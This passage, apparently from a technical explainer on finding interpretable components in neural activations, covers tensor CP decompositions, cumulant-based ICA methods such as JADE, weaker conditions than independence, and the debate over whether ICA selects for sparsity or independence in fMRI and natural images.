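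With only two indices, the formula reduces to the matrix product X = DS, and we can mix the components with any invertible matrix. The third index prevents this. For a fixed trial k, the slice of the tensor is

Tₖ = A diag(cₖ₁, …, cₖR) Bᵀ

where A and B hold the vectors for neurons and times. Every trial has the same A and B, and only the weights on the diagonal change. If A and B are square and invertible and no weight is zero, two trials are enough to find A, because

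T₁T₂⁻¹ = A diag(c₁₁/c₂₁, …, c₁R/c₂R) A⁻¹

The columns of A are therefore eigenvectors of a matrix computable from the data. If the ratios all differ, these eigenvectors are unique up to order and scale. The argument requires only that the components change by different factors between trials, not that their directions be orthogonal or their scores independent.

Cichocki and colleagues also give a more general condition, due to Joseph Kruskal. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number k for which every set of k columns is linearly independent. The CP decomposition is unique, up to order and scale, if the Kruskal ranks of its three matrices add up to at least 2R + 2.

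Tensor methods can even identify more components than there are neurons. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) cites a result that almost all I × I × I tensors of rank R have a unique decomposition if R < ⌈I³/(3I − 2)⌉ − 1. A 10 × 10 × 10 tensor can therefore have up to 34 identifiable components, whereas ten neurons can have at most ten uncorrelated linear scores.

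CP decompositions are harder to compute than PCA. Finding a tensor's rank is NP-hard in general, and noisy data never fit the model exactly. The usual algorithm, alternating least squares, fixes two of the three matrices, solves for the third and repeats. Unlike a matrix, a tensor may have no best approximation of a given rank. When it has none, two components can grow without limit during the fitting while almost cancelling each other, and the error keeps falling. Cichocki and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model is wrong for the data.

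A third index does not guarantee uniqueness by itself. The Tucker decomposition allows every combination of vectors, with weights in a smaller tensor called the core:

Tᵢⱼₖ = Σ gₚᵩᵣ aᵢₚ bⱼᵩ cₖᵣ

CP is the special case with a diagonal core, so each neuron vector combines with only one time vector and one trial vector. Without this restriction, we can again mix the columns of A with any invertible matrix and adjust the core to cancel the change.

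### Independent sources have diagonal cumulant tensors

A matrix of activations has only two indices, but its higher-order statistics have more. For variables with mean zero, the fourth-order cumulant tensor has the entries

κᵢⱼₖₗ = E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ] − E[xᵢxⱼ]E[xₖxₗ] − E[xᵢxₖ]E[xⱼxₗ] − E[xᵢxₗ]E[xⱼxₖ]

The subtracted terms add up to the fourth moment of a Gaussian with the same covariances, so the tensor is zero for Gaussian data. On whitened data, the diagonal entry κᵢᵢᵢᵢ is the excess kurtosis of coordinate i. The third-order tensor is E[xᵢxⱼxₖ], and the second-order one is the covariance matrix.

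Cumulants of every order are derivatives, at t = 0, of the function log E[exp(t₁s₁ + … + tₙsₙ)]. If the sources are independent, this function splits into a sum with one term per source, so every derivative that involves two different sources is zero. All the cumulant tensors of independent sources are therefore diagonal. Mixing the sources linearly, x = As, turns the fourth-order tensor into

κᵢⱼₖₗ(x) = Σᵣ kurt(sᵣ) aᵢᵣ aⱼᵣ aₖᵣ aₗᵣ

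for sources of variance one. This is a CP decomposition with four indices, and the mixing matrix A supplies the vectors for all of them. After whitening, the columns of A are also perpendicular, so ICA becomes the problem of finding an orthogonal decomposition of a tensor.

Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, prove that the solution is unique, up to order and sign, if a single cumulant tensor of order three or higher is diagonal with at most one zero on its diagonal. The sources need not be independent in any other respect. The proof resembles the curvature proof of Comon's theorem. A diagonal tensor of order r corresponds to the polynomial Σ λᵢxᵢʳ, whose curvature along axis i is proportional to λᵢxᵢʳ⁻². For the covariance matrix, r is 2 and the curvature is a constant proportional to the variance λᵢ, so two equal variances make the axes ambiguous. At higher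 orders the curvature varies with xᵢ, so even two sources with equal λ can be told apart, unless both values are zero.

A method that uses statistics of one fixed order can still miss a non-Gaussian source, such as the three-valued one with zero excess kurtosis. That source's third cumulant is also zero, so adding third-order statistics would not help. Mesters and Zwiernik cite a classical theorem that only a Gaussian has cumulants that are all zero beyond some order, so some higher cumulant of this source must be non-zero. But high-order cumulants are hard to estimate from limited data.

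### JADE

Jean-François Cardoso and Antoine Souloumiac published the best-known algorithm of this kind in 1993. Its name, JADE, stands for joint approximate diagonalisation of eigenmatrices. It whitens the data, estimates the fourth-order cumulants and cuts the tensor into matrices, one for each pair of indices i and j. For independent sources, each matrix has the form

Cⁱʲ = A diag(kurt(s₁)aᵢ₁aⱼ₁, …, kurt(sₙ)aᵢₙaⱼₙ) Aᵀ

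so all of them have the columns of A as eigenvectors. With real data they agree only roughly. JADE therefore looks for the one rotation that makes all of the matrices as diagonal as possible together. It usually does so by turning two axes at a time. In the simulations of *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis* (2014), this procedure was much faster than an alternative fixed-point algorithm and always reached the same solution.

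The two ±1 sources show why JADE uses many matrices. Suppose the whitened coordinates are 45 degrees away from the true axes. Then C¹¹ and C²² are both −I, so every direction is an eigenvector of both. C¹² has zeros on its diagonal and −1 elsewhere, and its eigenvectors are exactly the true axes. An older method that adds up the matrices Cⁱⁱ would fail here because it can separate only sources with different kurtosis. *Independent Component Analysis for Compositional Data* (2020) states that JADE requires only that at most one source have zero kurtosis.

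This takes a lot of computation. For p coordinates there are p² matrices, so a layer of 512 neurons would need 262,144, nearly half of them duplicates. The full tensor has about 2.9 billion distinct entries, and each is an average that has to be estimated from data. Researchers would have to reduce the number of dimensions first.

JADE also relies on independence. Cichocki and colleagues mixed two short signals with a correlation of 0.35 into five noisy channels. PCA failed because the signals were correlated and their directions weren't perpendicular, and JADE failed because the signals were dependent. They recovered the signals with a tensor decomposition that assumed a particular structure over time but not independence.

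### Sources that share their variance

Sources often fail to be independent because they become strong or weak together, even though they do not predict each other's values. Mesters and Zwiernik model this as sᵢ = τηᵢ, where the ηᵢ are independent with mean zero and a common random factor τ scales them all. Stock returns are a typical case, since many swing more widely in the same turbulent weeks. Similarly, all the scores for an input could grow with the length of its activation vector.

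The sources in this model are uncorrelated but not independent. If τ² is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and each ηᵢ has variance one, then E[s₁²s₂²] is 1.25, whereas it would be 1 if the sources were independent. The fourth-order tensor therefore has an off-diagonal entry κ₁₁₂₂ of 0.25, and Comon's theorem doesn't apply.

The third-order tensor is still diagonal, because E[sᵢsⱼsₖ] = E[τ³]E[ηᵢηⱼηₖ] is zero unless all three indices are equal. If all the sources are skewed, or all but one, this tensor is enough to identify them. If they are symmetric, all third cumulants are zero, and we have to use the fourth-order tensor. Its entries can be non-zero only when each index appears an even number of times, as in κ₁₁₂₂ and κ₁₁₁₁. Mesters and Zwiernik prove that this pattern also determines the directions, as long as certain sums of entries differ from source to source. In the model with one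 common factor, the ηᵢ must therefore have different kurtosis.

### Pairwise mean independence

Ribot and colleagues asked how far the relaxation could go. Their condition, pairwise mean independence, requires that

E[sᵢ | sⱼ] = E[sᵢ] for every pair i ≠ j

Under this condition, knowing one score may change the spread of another, but not its average. This is weaker than independence and stronger than zero correlation. It has to hold in both directions, which rules out the scores x and x² from the example of friendly and hostile texts, because the average of x² depends on x even though the average of x does not depend on x².

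At order four, pairwise mean independence makes every entry of the form κᵢⱼⱼⱼ zero. With three sources, a symmetric fourth-order tensor has 15 distinct entries, of which independence leaves 3 free and pairwise mean independence leaves 9. The table also includes mean independence, which requires that the average of any one score stay the same whatever values all the other scores take.

| Condition on three sources | Entries that may be non-zero at order four | Number | Kurtosis values that guarantee recovery from this tensor |
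|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | all | 15 | none |
| Pairwise mean independent | κᵢᵢᵢᵢ, κᵢᵢⱼⱼ, κᵢᵢⱼₖ | 9 | all different |
| Mean independent | κᵢᵢᵢᵢ, κᵢᵢⱼⱼ | 6 | all different |
| Independent | κᵢᵢᵢᵢ | 3 | at most one zero |

In whitened data, tilting the axis of source j slightly towards source i changes the excess kurtosis of the score along it at a rate of 4κᵢⱼⱼⱼ. Under the weaker condition these entries are zero, so a slight tilt away from any source axis leaves the kurtosis unchanged to first order. Ribot and colleagues call directions with this property eigenvectors of the tensor, and prove that a typical tensor with a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors has only one such set. The source axes are perpendicular, so they must be that set, which is why the weaker condition can suffice.

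The proof for two sources starts from the kurtosis at an angle θ from the first source, which is α + β cos 2θ + γ cos 4θ, where β is half the difference between the two sources' kurtosis. Its slope is −2β sin 2θ − 4γ sin 4θ. Adding 90 degrees to θ reverses the sign of the first term and leaves the second unchanged. For the slope to be zero at both θ and θ + 90°, β sin 2θ and γ sin 4θ must each be zero. If the two sources have different kurtosis, β isn't zero, so θ must be a multiple of 90 degrees, which means the direction lies along one of the true axes.

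If the kurtosis values are equal, as they are for the two ±1 sources, β is zero and the curve is also flat at 45 and 135 degrees. The rotated versions of these sources, u and v, are also pairwise mean independent, so the weaker condition holds for both pairs of axes. The nonlinear covariance E[y₁³y₂] did not reveal the error at 45 degrees because it is one of the entries that pairwise mean independence sets to zero.

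Requiring the sources to be non-Gaussian is therefore not enough. A point drawn uniformly from a disc has pairwise mean independent coordinates, but its distribution looks the same after every rotation. Ribot and colleagues give exact conditions for the two most used orders: at most one source may have a third cumulant of zero when third cumulants are used, and all the sources must have different fourth cumulants when fourth cumulants are used. If two fourth cumulants are nearly equal, the condition still holds, but estimation errors can easily hide the difference.

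### What happens when one condition is dropped

Suppose s₁ is mean independent of s₂ but not vice versa. Then κ₁₂₂₂ is zero but κ₂₁₁₁ may not be, so we know only that the kurtosis curve is flat at the second axis. But every kurtosis curve has a highest and a lowest point, which in general are not at right angles. Either could be the second axis, and the tensor provides no basis for choosing between them.

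Ribot and colleagues state this result for any number of sources and conclude that pairwise mean independence can't be weakened. Their argument is convincing for two sources but incomplete for more. For three or more sources, the proof rotates only the two axes in question and leaves the rest in place. This rotation also changes κ₃₁₁₁ and κ₃₂₂₂, which have to stay zero. Both stay zero only if κ₁₁₂₃ and κ₁₂₂₃ are already zero, which pairwise mean independence doesn't require.

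Pairwise mean independence is also not strictly necessary. Ribot and colleagues construct an example in which s₁ is a standard Gaussian and s₂ = (s₁² − 1)/√2. Because s₂ is a function of s₁, the sources are not pairwise mean independent. But κ₁₂₂₂ and κ₂₁₁₁ are both zero, and the sources' fourth cumulants are 0 and 12, so the fourth-order tensor still identifies the directions, regardless of the cumulants at other orders.

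Pairwise mean independent scores are still uncorrelated, so the relaxation does not help with correlated concepts such as "written in Korean" and "mentions Seoul".

### The algorithm and its tests

To find such sources, Ribot and colleagues whiten the data, estimate the fourth-order cumulant tensor and use gradient descent over rotations to minimise the sum of κᵢⱼⱼⱼ² over all pairs i ≠ j. For comparison, they also ran FastICA, JADE and a version of their search that includes all off-diagonal entries in the sum, which is a form of ICA.

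In one simulation, they moved gradually from two independent sources to two that were only pairwise mean independent, with a million samples at each step. Their method recovered the true axes throughout. The ICA methods recovered them only while the sources were close to independent, and failed from 60% of the way onwards. Under pairwise mean independence, the true axes are still a stationary point of ICA's objective. But once the off-diagonal cumulants are large enough, another rotation scores better, so even an ICA algorithm that finds the best rotation will return the wrong directions.

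The new method is hard to scale. With 25 random starting points, it failed with five or more sources. The number of starting points it needed grew roughly as 10ⁿ⁻² for n sources, or about 10,000 for six, so it is impractical for a whole layer of a network.

Ribot and colleagues also applied the methods to an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, with 64 electrodes and 91,648 time points. They reduced the data to five principal components, which held 93% of the variance, and measured the share of the tensor's size in entries that each condition requires to be zero. A share of 0 is a perfect fit. Except for PCA and JADE, each number is the best of 50 runs.

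| Method | Distance from pairwise mean independence | Distance from independence |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| FastICA | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| JADE | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| ICA by gradient descent | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| New method | 0.09 | 0.56 |

No rotation came close to independence, so full independence describes these five components poorly. The weaker condition, pairwise mean independence, fits much better, but it is also much easier to satisfy. With five sources, it leaves 50 of the 70 distinct entries free, while independence leaves only 5. The new method's advantage over ICA by gradient descent is small. The figures 0.10 and 0.55 come from different runs, and the ICA run that came closest to independence was 0.18 from pairwise mean independence. The new method did find a component for eye blinks, which is a standard check on EEG data.

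### Stacking covariance matrices

Higher-order cumulants are not the only way to build a tensor from a matrix of data. If the data come from several domains, such as different people or laboratories, we can compute one covariance matrix for each and stack them. Suppose the directions are the same everywhere and the sources are uncorrelated, but their variances change. The covariance matrix in domain k is then

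Cₖ = A diag(vₖ₁, …, vₖₙ) Aᵀ

where vₖᵣ is the variance of source r in that domain. These matrices are the slices of a CP decomposition, so the earlier argument about two trials applies.

In the example of the two neurons with source directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) if both sources have variance one in the first domain. If the first source has variance four in the second domain, the rows become (5, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying the second matrix by the inverse of the first gives a matrix with rows (4, −3) and (0, 1), whose eigenvectors are the true source directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1). PCA could not find these directions and ICA needed higher-order statistics, but two covariance matrices are enough, even if both sources are Gaussian.

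Time lags can replace domains. If x(t) is a mixture of source time series that are uncorrelated with each other at all lags, the lagged covariance E[x(t)x(t − k)ᵀ] has the same form as Cₖ, and the diagonal entries are each source's covariance with its own past. Sources whose autocorrelations decay at different rates can then be separated.

These methods still assume uncorrelated sources, an assumption that Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures*, remove. They let the sources have any covariance matrix G, as long as it is the same in all domains and each domain only rescales the sources. With the scales of domain k in a diagonal matrix Dₖ, the covariance becomes

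Cₖ = A Dₖ G Dₖ Aᵀ

This is no longer a CP decomposition, because correlated sources add products of different columns of A. Xu and colleagues still prove that A is unique, up to order and scale, if the scales vary enough. They suppose that a second solution exists whose sources are mixtures of the true ones. The correlation between any two of these mixtures would have to be the same in every domain. But rescaling the true sources changes the correlation between their mixtures, and with enough different scales it can stay constant only if each mixture contains a single true source.

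The number of domains that guarantees this grows quickly, from 70 for five sources to 715 for ten, whereas n domains are enough for n uncorrelated sources. Xu and colleagues describe the larger number as a worst case, and their simulations support this. Their algorithm fits A, G and the scales to the observed covariance matrices. With ten correlated sources and only ten domains, it recovered sources whose average correlation with the true ones was 0.998, compared with 0.78 for FastICA and 0.82 for a method that jointly diagonalises the covariance matrices. In a test with independent sources and 20 domains, both older methods scored 1.000 and the new one 0.994, so allowing for dependence reduced accuracy only slightly.

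They then applied the method to brain scans of 565 people at rest, treating each person as a domain. It found five components, some strongly correlated (up to 0.96). The older methods returned almost uncorrelated components, as their assumptions require. No one knows the true sources in these scans, so the result shows that the choice of criterion matters but not which answer is right. The method also replaces an assumption about the sources with one about the domains, namely that the correlations between sources are the same in each. If they differ from person to person, the theorem doesn't hold, although in simulations the accuracy fell only gradually.

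### Choosing the number of components

Reconstruction error cannot settle how many components to use, because adding components to the best fit never makes it worse. Researchers who use CP decompositions often rely on a check called core consistency, which Rasmus Bro and Henk Kiers introduced in 2003. After fitting R components, they keep the vectors fixed and compute the Tucker core that fits the data best. If the CP model is right, the core should be close to a diagonal tensor of ones. The score is

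100 · (1 − Σ(gₚᵩᵣ − δₚᵩᵣ)²/R)

where δₚᵩᵣ is 1 if all three indices are equal and 0 otherwise. With two components and a core that is perfect except for two stray entries of 0.5, the score is 75. When R is too large, the extra components tend to fit noise or split real components, large off-diagonal entries appear and the score drops. The usual advice is to take the largest R before the drop.

Zabir and Papalexakis (2017), in *Balancing Interpretability and Predictive Accuracy for Unsupervised Tensor Mining*, point out that an accurate decomposition can still be low in quality. If two components are copies of each other, removing one and rescaling the other leaves the predictions unchanged, but keeping both makes the result harder to interpret. They therefore combined core consistency with either reconstruction error or the ability to predict missing entries. In preliminary tests on random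 tensors of known rank, the combinations estimated the rank better than the baselines.

They treat core consistency as a stand-in for interpretability, which is a large assumption because the score measures only how well the data fit the CP form. A component can fit perfectly and still mean nothing to a person. Random tensors can't be used to test the connection because they contain no meaning to find. As with ICA, resampling the data is a useful second check. When Xu and colleagues refitted their model to 20 resampled versions of the brain scans, the new components had an average correlation of 0.88 with the originals.

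### What researchers have tried on neural networks

Most work connecting tensors with neural networks concerns the networks' weights or theory. Borsoi and colleagues review results on compressing weights, on which functions a network can represent, and on when its parameters can be recovered from its behaviour. The uniqueness of CP decompositions matters for parameter recovery, but there it applies to the parameters rather than to the components of activations.

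The main method for activations comes from neuroscience, where researchers call it tensor component analysis. In a typical use, *Single-Trial Representations of Decision-Related Variables by Decomposed Frontal Corticostriatal Ensemble Activity* arranges recordings from two brain areas by neuron, time and trial, aligns every trial to the moment of choice, and fits a CP decomposition. Each component consists of a group of neurons, a time course and a strength in each trial. The method also applies directly to recurrent networks, with hidden units in place of neurons, and Alex Williams and colleagues used it this way in 2018. It is harder to apply to a language model reading ordinary text, because the seventh word of one text does not correspond to the seventh word of another, so the texts would have to follow a common template.

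*Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs* (2021) applies tensor methods to generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator to turn a random vector into an image, and moving that vector in certain directions changes the image in predictable ways. Tensor methods are a natural choice for finding these directions because researchers had already used related models to separate an image's style from its content.

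Tensor component analysis does not test independence as a criterion. A CP decomposition of activations is unique because of the third index, and its scores may be strongly dependent, so interpretable components would support the CP model, not independence. The experiments by Ribot and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues do compare independence with weaker conditions, but they use simulated data and brain recordings rather than the activations of an artificial network. A direct test could reduce a layer's activations to a few dimensions, measure their distance from independence as Ribot and colleagues did for the EEG, and check whether the components closest to independence are also the easiest to describe.

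## Do these methods select for independence or for sparsity?

ICA algorithms seldom measure independence itself, so recognisable components are not yet evidence for independence. Total correlation is difficult to estimate from samples, so the algorithms maximise a stand-in that is easier to compute. The most popular stand-ins also favour sparse scores, which are near zero for most inputs and large for a few. An algorithm could therefore succeed because the sources are sparse, whether or not they are independent. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues argued in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (2009) that this happens with brain scans.

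### How the stand-in rewards sparsity

FastICA can reward sparsity through kurtosis, which is high for scores that are rarely active. In Infomax, the other widely used algorithm, the connection is more direct. Infomax passes every score u through an S-shaped function g with values between 0 and 1, and looks for the directions that maximise the joint entropy of the results. If g happens to be the cumulative distribution function of the sources, the true sources come out spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no other directions give a higher joint entropy. But as Bell and Sejnowski (1997) point out in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, one usually has to pick g without knowing these distributions. The standard choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). For whitened data, maximising the entropy then amounts to finding the rotation that minimises

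E[2 log cosh(u₁/2)] + … + E[2 log cosh(uₙ/2)]

For large scores, 2 log cosh(u/2) is close to |u| minus a constant, so this sum behaves much like the penalty Σ |fᵢ(x)| used to train an SAE.

For the two ±1 sources, the average penalty per score is 0.240 at the true axes and 0.232 at 45 degrees. Standard Infomax minimizes this penalty, so it selects the 45-degree axes, whose scores are sparser but dependent. FastICA with kurtosis finds the true axes because it searches for extreme kurtosis of either sign.

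Daubechies and colleagues derive the same penalty from probability theory. If each score has a density proportional to exp(−α|u|) and the data contain Gaussian noise, the most probable scores minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of Σ|u|. Methods that search for sparse representations minimise the same expression.

### Rectangles and checkerboards

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through blood flow in many small volumes, or voxels. Researchers usually treat each voxel as a data point and use ICA to find maps of the brain whose scores are independent over voxels. Daubechies and colleagues see no physical reason why the maps should be independent. But small maps with little overlap are nearly independent anyway. Two maps that each cover 1% of the voxels are independent if they share 0.01% of all voxels, which is almost the same as not overlapping.

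Daubechies and colleagues built pairs of artificial maps to distinguish independence from sparsity. Each map was a grid of 100 × 100 pixels with random noise throughout. Values averaged 2 inside an active rectangle and −1 in the background. The two rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the grid, so the maps were independent when the rectangles overlapped on exactly 3% of it. The researchers then ran Infomax and FastICA on two different mixtures of the maps.

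When the noise was equal in the rectangles and the background, both algorithms recovered the maps. When the rectangles had half as much noise as the background, both failed, although the maps were still independent. Moving the rectangles apart made the maps dependent, and both algorithms then succeeded. A slower ICA algorithm, which also estimates the shape of each source's distribution, recovered the independent maps but did less well on the maps with separated rectangles.

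Next, the researchers changed the size of the rectangles and slid one across the other in small steps. Size affected both algorithms' performance more than independence did. When the rectangles covered 4% and 5% of the grid, both algorithms recovered the maps at every position. With larger rectangles, FastICA did best when the maps were exactly independent, while Infomax succeeded only when the rectangles overlapped little or not at all.

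They also ran an experiment on three volunteers, who watched two flashing checkerboard wedges that each filled a third of a disc. When the wedges overlapped by 40 degrees, they were independent within the disc, since 40/120 = 120/360. In other sessions they overlapped more or not at all. They ran ICA on the voxels that responded to the disc, on a larger region and on the whole brain, and compared the results with maps recorded while each wedge flashed alone. The independent arrangement gave a marginal advantage at best. Adding voxels, which makes the maps sparser and less independent, improved the results in most cases. But it also gives the algorithm more data, and the results for the largest overlap differed substantially between the three volunteers.

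ICA also had trouble with maps that were not sparse. In older recordings of people looking at pictures of faces, houses and six other categories, the categories produced heavily overlapping patterns of activation. Infomax and FastICA each returned a single component for the whole task instead of one per category. When Daubechies and colleagues ran ICA on each category's recordings separately, the maps did contain detailed information. Matching them to maps from held-out recordings identified the right category 89% of the time with Infomax and 82% with FastICA, compared with 96% in the original analysis.

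### What the artificial maps contained

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, objecting mainly to how Daubechies and colleagues had used the word "source". Daubechies and colleagues had matched Infomax's function g to the values inside the active rectangle. But in ICA the source is the whole map, so its distribution combines the values from the rectangle and the background. For the medium and large rectangles, this combined distribution has two peaks and an excess kurtosis close to zero. FastICA, set to use kurtosis, therefore had almost no excess kurtosis to separate the sources by, and Infomax used a g suited to sources with one peak and heavy tails.

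Calhoun and colleagues then drew independent sources with the same blended distributions, mixed them with random matrices and averaged the results over 100 draws. They added a fourth size, a rectangle covering about 95% of the grid, because it gives the highest possible kurtosis. Besides standard Infomax and FastICA, they tested a version of Infomax designed for light-tailed sources, and ICA-EBM, a more flexible algorithm that handles both light and heavy tails. In the table, an error of 0 means perfect separation, and 1 means that every component mixes the two sources equally. Calhoun and colleagues count an error below 0.1 as good.

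| Share of grid covered | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax, standard | Infomax, light tails | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 5% | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 15% and 20% | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 48% and 50% | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| about 95% | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

ICA-EBM separated the sources at every size, and did best on rectangles that covered half of the grid. Independence is therefore enough for separation without sparsity, provided that the algorithm can handle the sources' distributions. Standard Infomax's errors close to 1 on the half-covered sources show that it settled near the 45-degree mixtures, as it would with the ±1 sources.

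Calhoun and colleagues also object that the original design changed several things at once, and the settings support this. Sliding the second rectangle 15 pixels towards the first gives the two maps a correlation of about 0.31 if the rectangles are large, but only about 0.09 if they are small, because background noise then dominates. The small maps were never very dependent, so the algorithms' success with them is weak evidence about whether dependence matters.

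The 95% rectangles are weaker evidence than Calhoun and colleagues suggest. Both standard algorithms did best on them, and they class these rectangles as the least sparse case because most of the grid was active. But ICA first subtracts the mean, which leaves most pixels near zero and about 5% far below it, as in a typical sparse score with its sign reversed. Calhoun and colleagues themselves note that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero.

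Calhoun and colleagues also tested only independent sources, so their tests could not show what happens with dependent ones. They did not repeat the checkerboard experiment either. They have the stronger case, however, against the claim that flexible ICA algorithms do badly on real scans. Daubechies and colleagues gave no data for that claim, while Calhoun and colleagues cite several later studies in which such algorithms outperformed both FastICA and Infomax.

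### Sources that take turns

The two research groups also disagreed about an example relevant to sparse features. Each data point is equally likely to belong to either of two classes. In the first class, the scores along directions a and b are Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 respectively. In the second class, the standard deviations are swapped. Infomax and FastICA both find a and b. Since ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources, Daubechies and colleagues concluded that sparsity must be responsible.

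Calhoun and colleagues answered, correctly, that the sources are not Gaussian. Across all the data, the score along a is a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, and they measured an excess kurtosis above 3 for both sources. But Daubechies and colleagues are also right that the sources are dependent, because one is typically small when the other is large. The average of a²b² is 0.01, whereas independence would require about 0.26.

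ICA succeeds here even though Comon's theorem does not apply. After whitening, a score halfway between the two sources is always the sum of one wide and one narrow Gaussian, so it is exactly Gaussian and easy to tell from the true sources. If the sources were independent with the same distributions, the halfway score would still have an excess kurtosis of about 1.4. ICA can thus find sources more easily when they tend not to be active together than when they are independent. This may also help explain ICA's success with the separated rectangles.

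ICA does not always select for sparsity instead of independence, since ICA-EBM and the light-tailed Infomax recovered independent sources that were not sparse. However, standard Infomax searches for heavy-tailed scores, which in practice are usually sparse, and both it and FastICA can find sparse sources that are clearly dependent. Calhoun and colleagues accept that ICA sometimes separates dependent sources and say this was widely known before 2009.

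### Edges in natural images

A similar question came up earlier in research on vision. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges with a particular position and orientation. Barlow's theory suggested that a code with independent elements should contain such edge detectors. Bell and Sejnowski tested this by running Infomax on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar subjects.

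PCA on these patches gives gratings that stretch across the whole patch, and symmetric whitening gives small spots centred on single pixels. Both produce uncorrelated scores. Infomax found filters in between these two. In *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, a shorter account of the experiment, Bell and Sejnowski count one filter for overall brightness, 106 oriented filters and 37 small checkerboard patterns. The average excess kurtosis of the infomax scores was 10.04, compared with 3.74 for PCA and 4.5 for symmetric whitening.

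Bruno Olshausen and David Field had already obtained similar filters through sparse coding, which represents each patch with as few active elements as possible and does not require independence. When Bell and Sejnowski ran Infomax on Olshausen's preprocessed images, the two sets of patterns looked alike. They explained this by the link between entropy and total correlation. If the joint entropy is fixed, lowering the scores' separate entropies also makes the scores less dependent. A sparse score has low entropy for its variance, so when the sources have heavy tails, making the scores sparser is much the same task as making them more independent.

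The two methods diverge once these conditions fail. Bell and Sejnowski note that sparse coding can use more directions than there are pixels, ignore directions with little variance and allow correlated scores. An SAE can do the same. Bell and Sejnowski also acknowledge that their algorithm assumes heavy tails, and expect that one without this assumption would find a few components with light tails.

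### How much dependence ICA removes

The filters look meaningful, but their appearance does not show how much more independent their scores are than those of other whitened components. Bethge (2006) measured this in *Factorial coding of natural images*, using patches from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 pixels. The methods he compared produce very different filters, but the amounts of total correlation they removed differed by at most 5%. The extra gain from ICA was always below 2%.

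Other researchers had reported far larger gains, about 20% for grey images and more than 100% for colour. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, therefore re-examined the colour images that had produced the largest estimate. To favour ICA, they started from the FastICA solution and refined it with the same model of the scores that they used for the final measurement. For comparison, they whitened the data and applied a random rotation. The figures below are in bits per component.

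| Measure | Colour | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Total correlation removed by random whitening | 4.07 | 3.13 |
| Additional amount removed by PCA | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Additional amount removed by ICA | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Coding cost, random whitening | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| Coding cost, ICA | 1.78 | 1.85 |
| Coding cost, spherical model | 1.67 | 1.65 |

Choosing ICA's rotation over a random one accounts for 3.2% of the total reduction in colour and 2.4% in grey. The gain over PCA is only 1.7% for colour and 1.3% for grey, in line with Bethge's earlier result. Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce the larger estimates in earlier papers or explain the difference, because those papers did not clearly describe their estimation procedure.

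A small percentage could mean that neighbouring pixels are so strongly correlated that whitening removes most of the dependence. The last row of the table rules out the possibility that ICA removes nearly all of the dependence that whitening leaves. The spherical model fits the images better than ICA, although it has only two adjustable parameters, against 10,440 for ICA on the colour patches. It assumes that the density of a whitened patch depends only on the patch's distance from the origin, so it treats all directions alike.

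The likely reason is the kind of dependence that Mesters and Zwiernik model with a common factor. In a high-contrast patch, many scores are large at once, whatever their signs. ICA's model cannot represent this because it assumes that the size of one score carries no information about the others. A few bits can still matter a great deal to an observer, and Eichhorn and colleagues point out that changes in higher-order statistics can alter how a texture looks.

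### Testing the scores for remaining dependence

The edge filters are among the most recognisable components ICA has produced, yet their scores are clearly dependent. So finding an easily described component in a neural network is not evidence that the network's underlying variables are independent. Independence has to be tested separately, on the components' scores.

Eichhorn and colleagues used a test that can be applied directly to activations. The test shuffles each component's ICA scores among the data points, separately for every component. This preserves the distribution of each component's scores but removes any dependence between components. The test then rotates both the original and the shuffled scores to the same random axes. If the original scores were independent, the two rotated sets should have the same distribution.

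For natural images, the real and shuffled scores differ after rotation. In the 2008 preprint of *Natural Image Coding in V1*, the rotated shuffled scores are almost exactly Gaussian, as the central limit theorem predicts for sums of many independent scores. Their entropy is about 0.001 bits below that of a Gaussian, while the entropy of the real scores is about 0.1 bits below.

Bell and Sejnowski's kurtosis figures support the same conclusion. A random mixture of 144 independent scores, each with an excess kurtosis of 10, would have an excess kurtosis of only about 0.2, but the PCA scores had 3.74. PCA's rotation is not random, but its gratings cover the whole patch, so each should combine many of the small ICA filters.

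Shuffling shows whether dependence remains but not which components are dependent. To find them, one can correlate the squared scores of each pair, which should give zero if the two components are independent. A positive correlation means that the two tend to be strong together, and a negative one means that one tends to be strong when the other is weak, as with the sources in the two-group example.

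The directions can be correct even if the components remain dependent. Mesters and Zwiernik proved that sources sharing a common factor can still be identifiable if they are skewed or differ in kurtosis. But if the common factor multiplies independent Gaussian variables of equal variance, the data have the same distribution after every rotation. ICA will still return heavy-tailed scores, but its directions will depend on the sample and the starting point. Natural images do not quite fit this case, since Bell and Sejnowski obtained similar filters from several random starts. A layer of activations therefore needs both the shuffling test and the reruns that Hyvärinen recommends.

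## Do independent components of word embeddings carry distinct meanings?

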